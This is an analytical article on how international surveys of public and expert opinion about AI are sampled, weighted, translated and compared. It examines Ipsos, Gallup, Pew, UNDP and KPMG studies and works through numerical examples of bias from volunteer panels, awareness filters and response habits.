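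Routing has one advantage for surveys about AI. Respondents don't choose the subject, so they can't join out of interest in AI, as people could when a newsletter about AI led them to AI Digest's forecasting survey. They join because they spend time online and want small rewards. This selection isn't neutral either, since Pew found that people who use the internet less often are more likely to be concerned about AI.

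Researchers disagree about when these samples are suitable. The AAPOR report by Baker and colleagues advised against using volunteer panels when the aim is an accurate estimate for a population. Doug Rivers of Stanford University, a member of the group that wrote it, disagreed with its conclusions and asked AAPOR to remove his name. Gallup calls random samples more accurate, but it still uses volunteers for some projects and points out that recruiting volunteers is the only practical way to run an online survey in many countries.

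### What a quota repairs

Volunteers rarely resemble the population, so survey companies set *quotas*, which are target numbers of respondents for each age group, sex, region and so on. Once the quota for young women is full, the company turns away any more young women.

Half of the country's adults are under 45. Of these, 60% have a good opinion of AI, compared with 40% of older adults, so the true national figure is 50%. In both age groups, people who like AI are twice as likely as others to join the panel, and 80% of the panel's members are under 45.

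| Share with a good opinion of AI | Under 45 | 45 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| The panel as it stands | 75% | 57% | 71% |
| Quota sample, half from each age group | 75% | 57% | 66% |

The quota sample has exactly the right age mix, but its estimate is still 16 points too high. Quotas removed the 5 points of error that came from having too many young people. They couldn't remove the rest because it arises within each age group, among people with the same recorded characteristics.

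In its slides, Ipsos describes a river sample with quotas as "representative on key demographics", which is also true of the invented sample. Quotas also fill at different speeds. Gallup warns that late in a survey, only the quotas for the hardest-to-reach groups are still open, which gives people who want the reward a reason to pretend they belong to one of those groups.

### Why Ipsos gives a "credibility interval"

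The margin of sampling error applies only to random samples, so Ipsos reports a *credibility interval* instead. *Credibility Intervals for Online Polling*, a 2012 Ipsos paper, gives the reasoning. In this Bayesian method, the pollster starts with a belief about the true percentage and updates it with the survey's answers. According to the paper, the starting belief can draw on earlier polls, past election results and expert judgement.

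The interval that Ipsos prints uses none of this. Its calculation starts from the belief that every percentage between 0 and 100 is equally likely, which has about the same effect as adding two imaginary respondents, one who says yes and one who says no. Among 1,000 real ones they make no visible difference. Ipsos then allows for the precision lost to weighting with a fixed *design effect* of 1.3, the factor by which weighting increases the variance. The result is

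1.96 × √(1.3 × 0.25 / n)

This is the textbook margin of error multiplied by the square root of 1.3, or about 1.14.

| Sample size | Textbook margin of error | Ipsos credibility interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

A margin of error concerns repeated random draws, whereas a 95% credibility interval means that the true figure has a 95% chance of lying within it, provided the pollster's model is right. The critical assumption in Ipsos's model is that the sample is "conditionally ignorable", meaning that once the pollster has controlled for traits such as age and education, a person's opinion has nothing to do with their chance of being in the sample.

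This assumption fails in the invented country, where, within each age group, people who like AI are twice as likely as others to join the panel. With 1,000 respondents, Ipsos's formula would give 66%, plus or minus 3.5 points, when the true figure is 50%.

AAPOR replied with *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012). It accepted the statistics as legitimate but warned that nobody can easily check such a model, so the public shouldn't rely on the interval as it would on a margin of sampling error. It also conceded that random polls have a similar problem, because so many people refuse to take part that pollsters must rely on adjustments.

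*Our Brave New World*, Ipsos' reply to AAPOR's statement, calls the statement fair and defends the company's practice of blending several panels with visitors from social media and reward sites. Blending is a sensible way to reduce the effect of any single panel's quirks, because each source misses different people. But it does not help with people whom every online source misses, and in poorer countries they can be a large part of the population.

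In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries in September and October 2025. In the United States it used a panel recruited at random and reported a margin of sampling error of 3.2 points. In the other 20 countries it used its own panel, partners' panels and river sampling, and reported a credibility interval of 3.8 points. Both figures measure chance variation in a sample of 1,000, but only the American sample involved a random draw from the population. A reader comparing the two figures could easily conclude, wrongly, that the American results are only slightly more reliable.

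The release also gives an "adjusted" interval of 5.3 points, based on a design effect of 1.5. The 5.3 figure looks like a mistake. Multiplying the textbook margin of 3.1 by the square root of 1.5 gives 3.8, so the release's first figure already includes the adjustment. The 5.3 happens to equal 3.8 plus 1.5, and the usual formula would need a design effect of about 2.9 to produce it.

### The AI Monitor and its "connected" samples

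Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries for the 2026 edition of the AI Monitor. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that almost equal numbers of people are excited and nervous about AI, and that people in Asia and Latin America are more positive than people in Europe and North America.

Ipsos warns that 15 of its 32 national samples are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and asks readers to treat them as reflecting a more "connected" part of the country. On average, about 67% of respondents in these 15 countries agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 46% in the other 17.

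The two groups differ in both their countries and their kind of sample, so the 21-point gap could reflect differences in opinion between countries as well as bias. Most of the 15 countries in one group are in Asia and Latin America, and most of the 17 in the other are in Europe and North America. The gap would measure the bias only if the two groups of countries held the same opinions, which the survey can't establish.

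As a rough calculation, suppose that 67% of connected people in each of the 15 countries really would answer positively, and that the survey misses everyone else. If this bias explained the whole gap, so that the true national figure was 46%, as in the other group, the people the survey misses would have to be much less positive.

| Share of adults the survey can reach | Share of the others who would have to see more benefits |
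|---|---|
| 30% | 37% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 65% | 7% |
| 70% | impossible (below zero) |

One Ipsos result hints at how far rich and poor differ. Across the 32 countries, 70% of workers in high-income households said that AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 60% in middle-income and 54% in low-income households. If the people a survey misses made up half of the country and were 16 points less positive than those it reaches, its result would be 8 points too high. That is a large error for a poll, but well short of 21 points. The true difference between the people reached and those missed could be greater, since Ipsos did reach the low-income workers in this comparison.

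Other surveys suggest that much of the gap is real. Diego-Rosell found the same worry in Western countries using Gallup's telephone and doorstep interviews. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reproduces the 2025 results of the AI Monitor. In those results, 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI, the highest share of the 30 countries, and the United States had the lowest at 31%. Nearly everyone in Singapore is online, so a shortage of offline people can't explain much of its lead.

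Samples from the 17 countries without a warning can also be biased, because their respondents are volunteers too and the warning covers only traits that Ipsos can compare with a census.

### When volunteers say yes

Gallup found in experiments that volunteers are more likely than randomly chosen people to agree with a statement or answer "yes". This matters for the AI Monitor, which mostly asks whether people agree with statements, for example that AI products make them nervous. In 2025, an average of 53% agreed that such products made them excited, and 52% agreed that they made them nervous.

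If one respondent in ten agreed with everything, both figures would be inflated, and the shares among the other nine would be about 48% and 47%. The automatic agreers would also all count as feeling both emotions, and a central finding of the 2026 edition is that many people do. Ipsos may still be right that many people are excited and nervous at once, since Pew's random samples also contain many who are equally concerned and excited. But asking volunteers whether they agree with statements is a poor way to measure how many.

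The Google survey instead asked respondents to choose whether AI in the workplace will create new jobs and ultimately help workers, or eliminate jobs and ultimately hurt them. Respondents across the 21 countries split 50–50. In South Korea, according to Stanford HAI, more than 60% expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. A few months later, in the Pew survey that Lippert reported, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

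If both samples represented the same public and nobody changed their mind, at least 36% of South Koreans would have had to expect fewer jobs and still choose the answer about new jobs. Some may have, because that answer also included the hope that workers would benefit in the end. But it seems unlikely that more than a third did, so the samples probably differed as well.

The same survey suggests, however, that the use of volunteers does not explain every result. Among the Americans, whom Ipsos recruited at random, 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs, close to the 71% who expected fewer jobs in Pew's survey. Among the Canadians, who were volunteers, 68% expected AI to eliminate jobs.

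### Telephone quotas in the United Nations survey

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used a mixture of random and quota methods for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). The survey covers 21 countries with 63% of the world's population, and interviewers worked in 36 languages. According to UNDP's one-page note on the fieldwork, the polling company GeoPoll interviewed 21,214 people, about 1,000 in each country, between November 2024 and January 2025. It used telephone interviews except in Germany and the United States, where it used online panels recruited at random.

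According to the note, GeoPoll "in some cases" dialled random numbers and applied quotas for age, gender and education. The numbers are random, but anyone who doesn't answer is replaced by someone in the same quota group who does. The finished sample therefore matches its quotas however many people refused, and the note gives no response rate. Still, phone calls reach people in Pakistan and the Comoros whom a web panel would miss.

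UNDP's *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low* reported that half of respondents thought their jobs could be automated, six in ten expected AI to affect their employment positively, and only 13% feared that it could lead to job losses. In the 2025 AI Monitor, a little over a third of respondents thought it likely that AI would replace their current job within five years. This is compatible with half of UNDP's respondents thinking their jobs could be automated, because people can think that without expecting it to happen.

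The gap between UNDP's 13% and Pew's median of 46% expecting fewer jobs probably has more to do with the questions than with the sampling. UNDP asked about people's own employment, while Pew asked about jobs in the whole country. People often expect trouble for others but not for themselves, and in the AI Monitor, too, North Americans and Europeans were more positive about their own jobs than about the job market.

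UNDP describes its results as those of respondents worldwide, although an unweighted average of its interviews would give the Comoros about as much weight as India.

### An online survey of workers in 47 countries

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran an even larger study, an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, or about 1,030 per country. Its main finding about work was that 58% of employees used AI on the job at least semi-regularly. The share was more than 80% in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and about half in most European and North American countries.

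Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents were much more urban and educated than the population, which may overstate how much the country's workers use AI. It also notes that data on AI use across whole populations show the opposite pattern, with more use in richer countries. The two patterns could both be right, because one describes employees and the other everyone. But a sample of people who answer web surveys would produce the same reversal, since these people differ more from the average worker in poorer countries.

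In the study, the differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. This check is useful but addresses only part of the problem. It in effect compares graduates in Lagos with graduates of the same age in Berlin, so the surplus of graduates in the Nigerian sample no longer matters. But graduates who answer surveys online may be less typical of all graduates in Nigeria than in Germany.

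### Public First and the home vote

Public First, a British research firm that usually polls online, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a poll published in June 2026. GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. If Public First recruited online as usual, the samples from Nigeria, Indonesia and Vietnam probably consist of people with internet access, who hear more about AI than people without it.

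The poll drew most attention for its finding that much of the world now sees China as the leading power in AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) made this its headline finding, but also reported that just over half of Americans and majorities in Japan, India and Vietnam favoured the United States. The Next Web added that people trusted models from their own country more.

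That preference makes the choice of countries important. The 15 countries include the United States but not China. If half of the American respondents named American models as the ones they trust most, and each country counted equally, their answers would add more than 3 points to the average for American models (50 divided by 15). Chinese models get no such boost. The finding that people believe China leads is more reliable, because no Chinese respondents contributed to it.

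### Small samples from many countries

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in decisions about AI, runs the Global Dialogues. In each round, it recruits about 1,000 people from some 70 countries through an online research platform. They answer questions, write opinions in their own words and vote on one another's opinions. Participants have tended to trust their AI chatbots more than the companies that make them.

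A thousand people from 70 countries means about 14 per country. Even for a random sample, the margin of error with 14 people would be 26 percentage points, so the dialogues can't be used to compare countries. They are better suited to finding which arguments people from very different places accept. For that purpose it matters less that the participants are volunteers, although the dialogues still exclude people who rarely go online.

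### How a country average becomes "the world"

Most readers learn of the AI Monitor's results second-hand. Ipsos's summary of the 2026 edition reports that 54% "on average across 32 countries" say AI products have already changed their lives. Ipsos's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of key figures for American readers, restates this as 54% of adults across 32 countries.

Ipsos's figure is an average that counts each country equally, so it can differ from the share of all adults who agree. Suppose one country has 100 million adults, of whom 40% agree, and another has 5 million, of whom 80% agree. The country average is 60%, but only 42% of adults in the two countries combined agree.

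The 2026 AI Index opens its chapter on public opinion by stating that "globally" the share of respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The chapter does say that the survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries and that the list of countries has changed over time. A footnote adds that Ipsos supplied Chinese data for 2025 that may not appear in its published reports.

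As with Pew's country medians, a change in the list of countries can move the average by itself. With a 21-point gap like the one in the 2026 data, replacing one of the less positive countries with one of the more positive ones would raise a 30-country average by 0.7 points (21 divided by 30). The whole 4-point rise would take about six such replacements, so some of it is probably real.

The chapter omits Ipsos's warning about connected samples. It calls Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic in the world and reports that nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in a year, but doesn't mention that online samples from Indonesia, Thailand or India leave out much of the rural population. A reader would take the figures for the opinion of Indians or Indonesians in general.

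Stanford HAI clearly knows about the problem, because it explains it a few pages later for the KPMG and Melbourne study, using Nigeria as the example. But the highlights at the front of the chapter repeat the 58% of employees "globally" and the shares above 80% in Nigeria and India, while the caveat about the sample appears only in the text and a footnote further on.

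## Translation, definitions of AI, and people who have not heard of it

A survey of dozens of countries needs a questionnaire in each country's main languages, even when the pollster picks respondents at random. The languages offered affect who can answer, and the wording of the translations affects what the answers mean. Surveys about AI are harder still because many people in poorer countries have never heard of it.

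### Who drops out when the language is wrong

A survey loses any randomly chosen person who has no language in common with the interviewer. This does little harm in the United States, where Pew Research Center interviews its American panel in English and Spanish. If 2% of adults couldn't answer in either language, and 80% of them were mainly concerned about AI compared with 50% of everyone else, including them would raise the national figure by 0.6 points.

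Saving money by translating a survey into fewer languages would bias the results far more in India. Suppose a survey in Hindi and English could reach 60% of Indian adults, and most of the rest lived in the south and east. If 40% of the people it reached were concerned about AI and 55% of the others were, the survey would report 40% when the true figure was 46%. Weighting by age and sex would not reveal this error.

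The United Nations survey avoided much of this loss by using interviewers in 36 languages, but translation mistakes are harder to find when a survey uses many languages. UNDP's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* lists 1,030 interviews in India. If those were spread evenly over ten languages, each version would have about 100 answers and a margin of error of about 10 points. A poor translation that moved the answers in one language by 10 points could look like chance variation. It would shift India's result by only one point, but in a country surveyed in one language it would shift the national result by 10.

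### What 48 people took "AI" to mean

Before adding questions about AI to its World Poll, Gallup tested drafts in *cognitive interviews*. Carlson, in *Gallup's Approach to Cognitive Interviews*, describes these as open-ended conversations in which people explain how they understand each question. In November and December 2025, local interviewers spoke to 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, including both users and non-users of AI.

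Lau and Nugroho report that participants generally took AI to mean chatbots. They often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use for predictions, and some South Africans used "ChatGPT" to mean AI in general. Someone who relies on AI all day but doesn't use chatbots might therefore sincerely tell an interviewer that they never use AI.

Gallup first tried to give everyone the same idea of AI by defining it abstractly, as something that lets computers do things that usually require human thinking. In all four countries, this definition confused people more than it helped. The final version instead lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names AI tools that people in each country are likely to know.

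Naming popular chatbots in a survey question makes it easier to answer but narrows it. Respondents will probably judge AI by those chatbots, and not by facial recognition or software that screens job applicants. Pew's 2025 questionnaire described AI as learning tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures". This difference in wording may also help explain why Gallup's results are more positive than Pew's.

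The *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for communications technology, recommends that household surveys define AI abstractly, as technologies that imitate logical reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. This conflicts with Gallup's finding only if interviewers read the definition aloud. A statistical office could instead use the definition to decide which tools belong on a list, then read people the list. ITU also recommends asking only about *conscious* use, so it would not matter if respondents forgot their smart home devices, as Gallup's participants did.

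Another draft question asked whether AI's future made people "more hopeful or more worried". Many participants had plenty to say but wouldn't choose one. One Indian woman called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but also feared that it would kill people because it knows their weaknesses. Others distinguished between their own prospects and those of young workers, or between AI today and AI in the future. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happy, sad and worried, so that one person can report several.

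Gallup also decided to put the attitude questions to "aware nonusers", who have heard of AI but don't use it, and to monitor during the 2026 fieldwork whether this group understands the questions. In the interviews, aware nonusers knew less than users did, but many gave reasoned answers, and one in India explained that AI tools improve with more training data. People who have never heard of AI skip the attitude questions.

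About a dozen interviews per country can show that a question confuses people, but not how many people it confuses. Gallup's World Poll covers more than 140 countries, but Gallup held none of these interviews in East Asia or the Arab world.

### Who counts in the percentage

Skipping people who have never heard of a subject is called an *awareness filter*, and it changes what a percentage describes. If 81% of adults have heard of AI, the median in Gallup's first 37 countries, and half of those feel positive about it, the positive share of all adults is

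0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405

or about 40%. For half of all adults in such a country to be positive, 62% of the aware ones would have to be (0.5 divided by 0.81). This affects the 25 countries where, as Chalfant reported, most adults aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. With 81% awareness, a 55% majority of aware adults is 45% of all adults. Gallup's comparison of positive with negative feelings is safer, because counting the unaware as having neither shrinks both shares in the same proportion.

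Excluding people who have not heard of AI can also reverse the order of two countries. Suppose 95% of adults in one country have heard of AI and 45% of those like it, while in another country 50% have heard of it and 70% of those like it. Support is higher in the second country among people who have heard of AI, but 43% of all adults like AI in the first country and 35% in the second.

Trends are open to the same distortion. Suppose half of a country's adults have heard of AI and 70% of them like it. A few years later, another 30% of adults have heard of it, and 40% of this new group like it. The published figure for adults who have heard of AI falls from 70% to 59%, although nobody has changed their mind. Gallup plans to compare its results over time, and awareness can rise fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard at least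 a little about AI rose from 85% in 2022 to 96% in 2026.

Pew's 25-country survey in 2025 asked respondents how much they had heard about AI, and then asked all of them, including those who had heard nothing, whether its growing use made them concerned or excited.

| Country | Had heard at least a little about AI | Gave an opinion on it | Smallest possible share with an opinion who didn't report having heard of AI |
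|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 74% | 28% |
| Kenya | 48% | 90% | 42% |
| Indonesia | 54% | 95% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 61% | 80% | 19% |
| Germany | 96% | 99% | 3% |

In Kenya, at least four adults in ten gave an opinion about AI without having reported hearing of it before. Many were probably reacting to the one-sentence definition in the previous question. Such answers can mean very little. When researchers in Cincinnati asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, about a third offered an opinion on it. But leaving these people out is also a problem, because AI may affect their work whether or not they have heard of it, and excluding them removes mostly poorer people from a country's results.

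Even in surveys without a filter, the treatment of "don't know" answers can change how countries rank. In Pew's 2025 results, 26% of Turks and 29% of Germans were more concerned than excited about AI. But 20% of Turks gave no answer, compared with 1% of Germans. Among people who answered, the concerned share was 33% in Turkey and 29% in Germany.

| Survey | Base of the percentages |
|---|---|
| Pew, 25 countries, 2025 | All adults, including those who had heard nothing about AI, with "don't know" counted separately |
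| Gallup, first 37 countries, 2026 | For AI's expected effects, adults aware of AI |
| Google and Ipsos, 21 countries, 2025 | All respondents unless a result has another label |

The last row comes from Google and Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026). Its "all respondents" are people who answered online, and few of them can have been unaware of AI. In poorer countries, recruiting online therefore has much the same effect as filtering out people who have not heard of AI.

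Pollsters sometimes change a filter or a definition between rounds. Until 2026, Pew Research Center asked only Americans who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had used one. In 2026 it also dropped the short introduction to its question about awareness of AI. The share who had heard of AI went from 95% to 96%, so dropping the introduction probably had little effect in the United States. Removing a definition could matter much more in India, where 19% of adults couldn't or wouldn't say in 2025 whether they had heard of AI.

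### National habits of answering

People who hold the same opinion may still answer differently. The habit of saying yes that Gallup found among volunteers, known as *acquiescence*, is also more common in some countries than in others. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries believe that AI does more good than harm. In one country nobody agrees out of habit. In the other, 15% agree with every statement, so the share agreeing is

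0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49

or 49%. That 9-point gap is nearly as large as the 11 points by which a typical country differed from the average in the ISSP's question about jobs.

A pollster can detect the habit of agreeing with everything by also asking about the opposite statement, that AI does more harm than good. If everyone takes a side, 60% believe this, and the share agreeing in the second country is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.60, or 66%. Adding the 49% who agree with the original statement gives 115%, and the surplus over 100% is the 15% who agree with everything. The check doesn't work on the AI Monitor's figures for excitement and nervousness, because a person can sincerely feel both.

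Gallup's yes/no questions about feelings allow for mixed emotions, but they are open to the same habit of agreeing, since someone who says yes to everything will report being happy, sad and worried. Pew's question avoids this by making people choose between concern, excitement and an equal mixture, but it is vulnerable to a preference for the middle option. In 2025, South Korea had Pew's lowest share of mainly concerned people, at 16%, and its highest share of equally concerned and excited people, at 61%. Among people who chose a side, 42% were concerned in both South Korea and Israel, compared with 83% in the United States. A preference for the middle therefore can't plausibly explain the gap between South Korea and the United States.

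A tendency to choose extreme answers can distort results from scales with many steps. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared how people in Germany and China rated statements about AI. Every Chinese participant who rated the misuse of AI by criminals gave it the highest possible risk. They may all have been deeply worried, or inclined to choose the end of a scale, but the result mainly suggests that very few people rated the statement, because such complete agreement would be almost impossible in a large sample.

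Bautista and colleagues reduced the problem for the ISSP's jobs question by combining "very" and "somewhat" worried. They counted scores of 0 to 3 out of 10 as discomfort with driverless cars, and this measure is more affected by the problem because an uneasy person who avoids low numbers may choose 4.

### How researchers check that answers are comparable

A survey question may need different wording in different countries to keep the same meaning. Pew Research Center asks people in most countries to place themselves on a scale from "extreme left" to "extreme right", but in Japan and South Korea the scale runs from "extremely progressive" to "extremely conservative".

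The traditional way to check a translation is *back-translation*. One translator puts the questionnaire into German, for example, and another, who hasn't seen the English, translates it back. If "concerned" comes back as "frightened", the German word is too strong. But back-translation can miss a bad translation. A translator might render "excited" as *aufgeregt*, which a second translator could easily turn back into "excited", although many Germans would use the word for someone who is nervous before an exam. That would be a serious mistake in a question that contrasts excitement with concern.

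*Team translation* is better at catching this kind of error. Two translators work separately, then meet a survey specialist to settle their differences before testing the result on a few people. If one has written *aufgeregt* and the other *begeistert* (enthusiastic), the team has to discuss which feeling the question is about. The European Social Survey uses this approach. Gallup's standard procedure for the World Poll includes a back-translation. In one version of the procedure, two translators work independently and a third person settles their differences.

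People may use the same scale differently even when the translation is perfect. *Anchoring vignettes* address this by asking everyone to rate the same invented person. Suppose Anna thinks about losing her job to AI once a week but sleeps well. A Finn calls Anna "a little worried" and a Filipino calls her "very worried", and each then describes themselves as "somewhat worried". The Finn is more worried than Anna and the Filipino less, although they gave the same answer. Political scientists used vignettes to compare how much say people felt they had in government. Chinese respondents had reported more say than Mexican respondents, and the correction reversed the order. The method assumes that everyone understands the description of Anna in the same way. It also takes up interview time, and the headline results from Pew, Gallup and Ipsos are percentages without this correction.

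Tests of *measurement invariance* look for the problem in the answers themselves. *Position* (2025), a paper about giving human psychological tests to AI systems, quotes the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ the underlying attitude and g the group. People with the same attitude should give the same spread of answers whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test this with a set of questions about one attitude, modelling each answer as

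answer = intercept + loading × attitude + noise

Suppose the answer to "AI makes me nervous" is 2.0 + 0.8 × worry in one country and 2.5 + 0.8 × worry in another, perhaps because the second translation uses a milder word. The loadings (0.8) are equal, so *metric invariance* holds and researchers can compare how strongly worry rises with age in the two countries. The intercepts (2.0 and 2.5) differ, so *scalar invariance* fails, and the second country's average would be half a point higher even if both publics were equally worried.

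*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) applied these tests to support for military AI in nine countries. Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered an index of model fit by only 0.002. For a single overall scale of support, also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by 0.015, more than the 0.01 that researchers usually tolerate. The paper therefore advises caution in comparing the countries' average support, which is the main result for most readers of a global survey.

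Such failures can also occur within one language. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) reports a test across three areas in which people might use AI. The loadings matched, but the researchers had to let a few intercepts vary. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) found that translated questionnaires had the same basic structure in three languages, but the fit worsened under the strictest test. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) uses a finer method, checking each question about trust in scientists for countries where it works differently.

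*Conditional Values* (2026) analyses attitudes to AI in 24 national samples. Using only the question components with at least 20 answers in every country barely changed the results, and the new estimates had a correlation of 0.994 with the old ones. Restricting the analysis to the 16 samples with fieldwork starting in 2024 gave a lower correlation, 0.935. The paper acknowledges that neither check could show that the questions meant the same thing in every language.

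These tests also need several questions about the same attitude. Pew measures concern and excitement with a single question, so researchers can't run the tests on it. They could run a version of them on Gallup's battery of questions about feelings.

### Researchers who answer in English

AI researchers disagree about how to define AI. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) reports two surveys, of 98 and 86 researchers, recruited mainly through international and American mailing lists. Respondents preferred definitions based on what a system can technically do, while policy documents tended to compare AI with human thinking. A regulator who quotes AI researchers may therefore have different systems in mind than the researchers do.

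Experts can also be unaware of the risks a survey asks about. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as avoiding being switched off. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried about catastrophe. Using an awareness filter as a quality check would therefore raise the average level of worry.

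Expert samples tend to miss researchers who do not publish in English. The conferences that supplied the names for ESPAI publish in English, and so do nearly all authors on arXiv, so a researcher who publishes only in Chinese journals is on neither list. An English questionnaire then reduces responses among those who are listed. O'Donovan and colleagues offered theirs only in English. The ESPAI questionnaire is also in English, which may partly explain why researchers who had studied in Asia responded somewhat less often.

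Only 8% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents who named a country worked in China. If authors in China made up 25% of the survey's list, they were about a quarter as likely to respond as the others. Language may not be the only cause, since people may also distrust a foreign survey or never see the email invitation.

By the same numbers, restoring China to 25% of the sample would raise the share of researchers who worry most about existential risk from 3% to about 9% at most. That upper limit assumes that everyone who named existential risk worked in China, which would mean about 38% of the respondents there. If 10% of the respondents in China had named it, about 2.4% of the others must have done so, and the overall figure would rise to about 4.3%. The language problem is therefore unlikely to overturn the finding that more than nine in ten researchers worry most about something else,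 but it could undermine a claim about what Chinese researchers themselves think.

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) draws on public statements found by searching in simplified Chinese for terms such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). The researchers gave priority to senior professors, experts at leading AI companies and government officials, and one of them translated the statements. The search shows that prominent people in China discuss extreme risks in their own language. It can't show how common the concern is, because the researchers deliberately collected statements that acknowledged such risks. Estimating how common it is would take a Chinese-language questionnaire and a list that includes researchers who publish only in Chinese.

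## The same questions put to experts and to the public

A *paired survey* puts the same questions to experts and the public at about the same time. Comparing an expert survey with another organization's public poll can't show how far the two groups disagree, because a difference in wording alone can produce a large gap. In a paired survey, if the word "concerned" raises the share choosing an answer by 5 points in both groups, the difference between them stays the same.

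Recruitment errors don't cancel like this, because a paired survey still needs two sampling frames. The measured gap between the public and experts is the true gap plus the error in the public result minus the error in the expert result. The invented institute reported that 40% of AI researchers support a limit on new AI systems, when the true share was 21%. If it also surveyed a perfect sample of the public and found 50% support, it would report that support was 10 points higher among the public, when the real gap is 29 points.

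### Pew's two surveys of 2024

In April 2025, Pew Research Center published the most quoted comparison of this kind. It surveyed only experts living in the United States, to avoid confusing the effects of nationality with those of expertise.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Panel recruited from random home addresses | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024 |
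| Fieldwork | 12–18 August 2024 | 14 August–31 October 2024 |
| Asked to take part | 5,961 | 7,933 |
| Answered | 5,410 | 1,013 |
| Response rate, counting people lost earlier | 3% | 12% |
| Weighted | Yes, by age, sex, education, party, internet use and other traits | No |

Pew first emailed its expert survey to 600 people in August and got very few answers, so it waited for the autumn term and rewrote the invitation to stress why the subject mattered. It then tested a $25 gift card offer on half of a group of 400, adopted it, and launched the full survey on 3 October. An invitation that stresses the subject may attract people with strong feelings about it, which is why other teams kept theirs vague. Of the 7,933 people invited, 6,850 never opened the questionnaire.

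The two questionnaires also differed slightly. Pew gave the public a one-sentence definition of AI before asking how they felt about it, while the published list of expert questions starts without one. The two groups probably had different ideas of what counts as AI anyway. 79% of the experts thought that people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public said they interact with it that often.

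| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
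| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

Enthusiastic experts may have been more likely to respond, but that could hardly explain the whole gap in excitement between experts and the public. If the true share of mainly excited experts were 11%, the same as the public's, those experts must have been seven times as likely to respond as other experts. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be 31%, still nearly three times the public's.

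### How far a different mix of experts would close the gap

The experts who answered were 74% men and 21% women. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company, and 40% were students. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, senior researcher Brian Kennedy says the team made the sample large enough to compare men with women, and that the difference between them was one of the study's striking findings. The gap in excitement between men and women was 23 points among the experts and 8 points among the public.

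Pew's breakdowns make it possible to estimate what other mixes of experts would have answered:

| Sample | Mainly excited | Mainly concerned | AI will be good for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew's experts | 47% | 15% | 56% |
| Half men, half women | 42% | 18% | 50% |
| Women only | 30% | 24% | 36% |
| University staff only | 45% | 15% | 55% |
| Company staff only | 54% | 12% | 63% |
| US adults | 11% | 51% | 17% |

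Balancing the sexes in the expert sample would narrow the gap in excitement from 36 points to about 31, and an all-female sample would still leave it at 19. A narrower list would widen the gap. Only about one in ten of the authors ESPAI invited were women, and with that share Pew's figure for expert excitement would be about 51%.

On some subjects, though, whether experts and the public differ depends on the mix of men and women among the experts. Among the experts, 43% of men but only 18% of women expected AI to be good for the environment, compared with 20% of the public. Pew asked half of the experts this question, so only about 100 women answered it, but they were clearly no more hopeful than Americans in general.

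Apparent agreement between experts and the public can also depend on where the sampled experts work. Pew found that 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, the share was 60% at universities and 39% at companies. If three-quarters of the expert sample had worked for companies and the rest for universities, the expert figure would have been about 44%, and the gap with the public would have been 15 points instead of 4.

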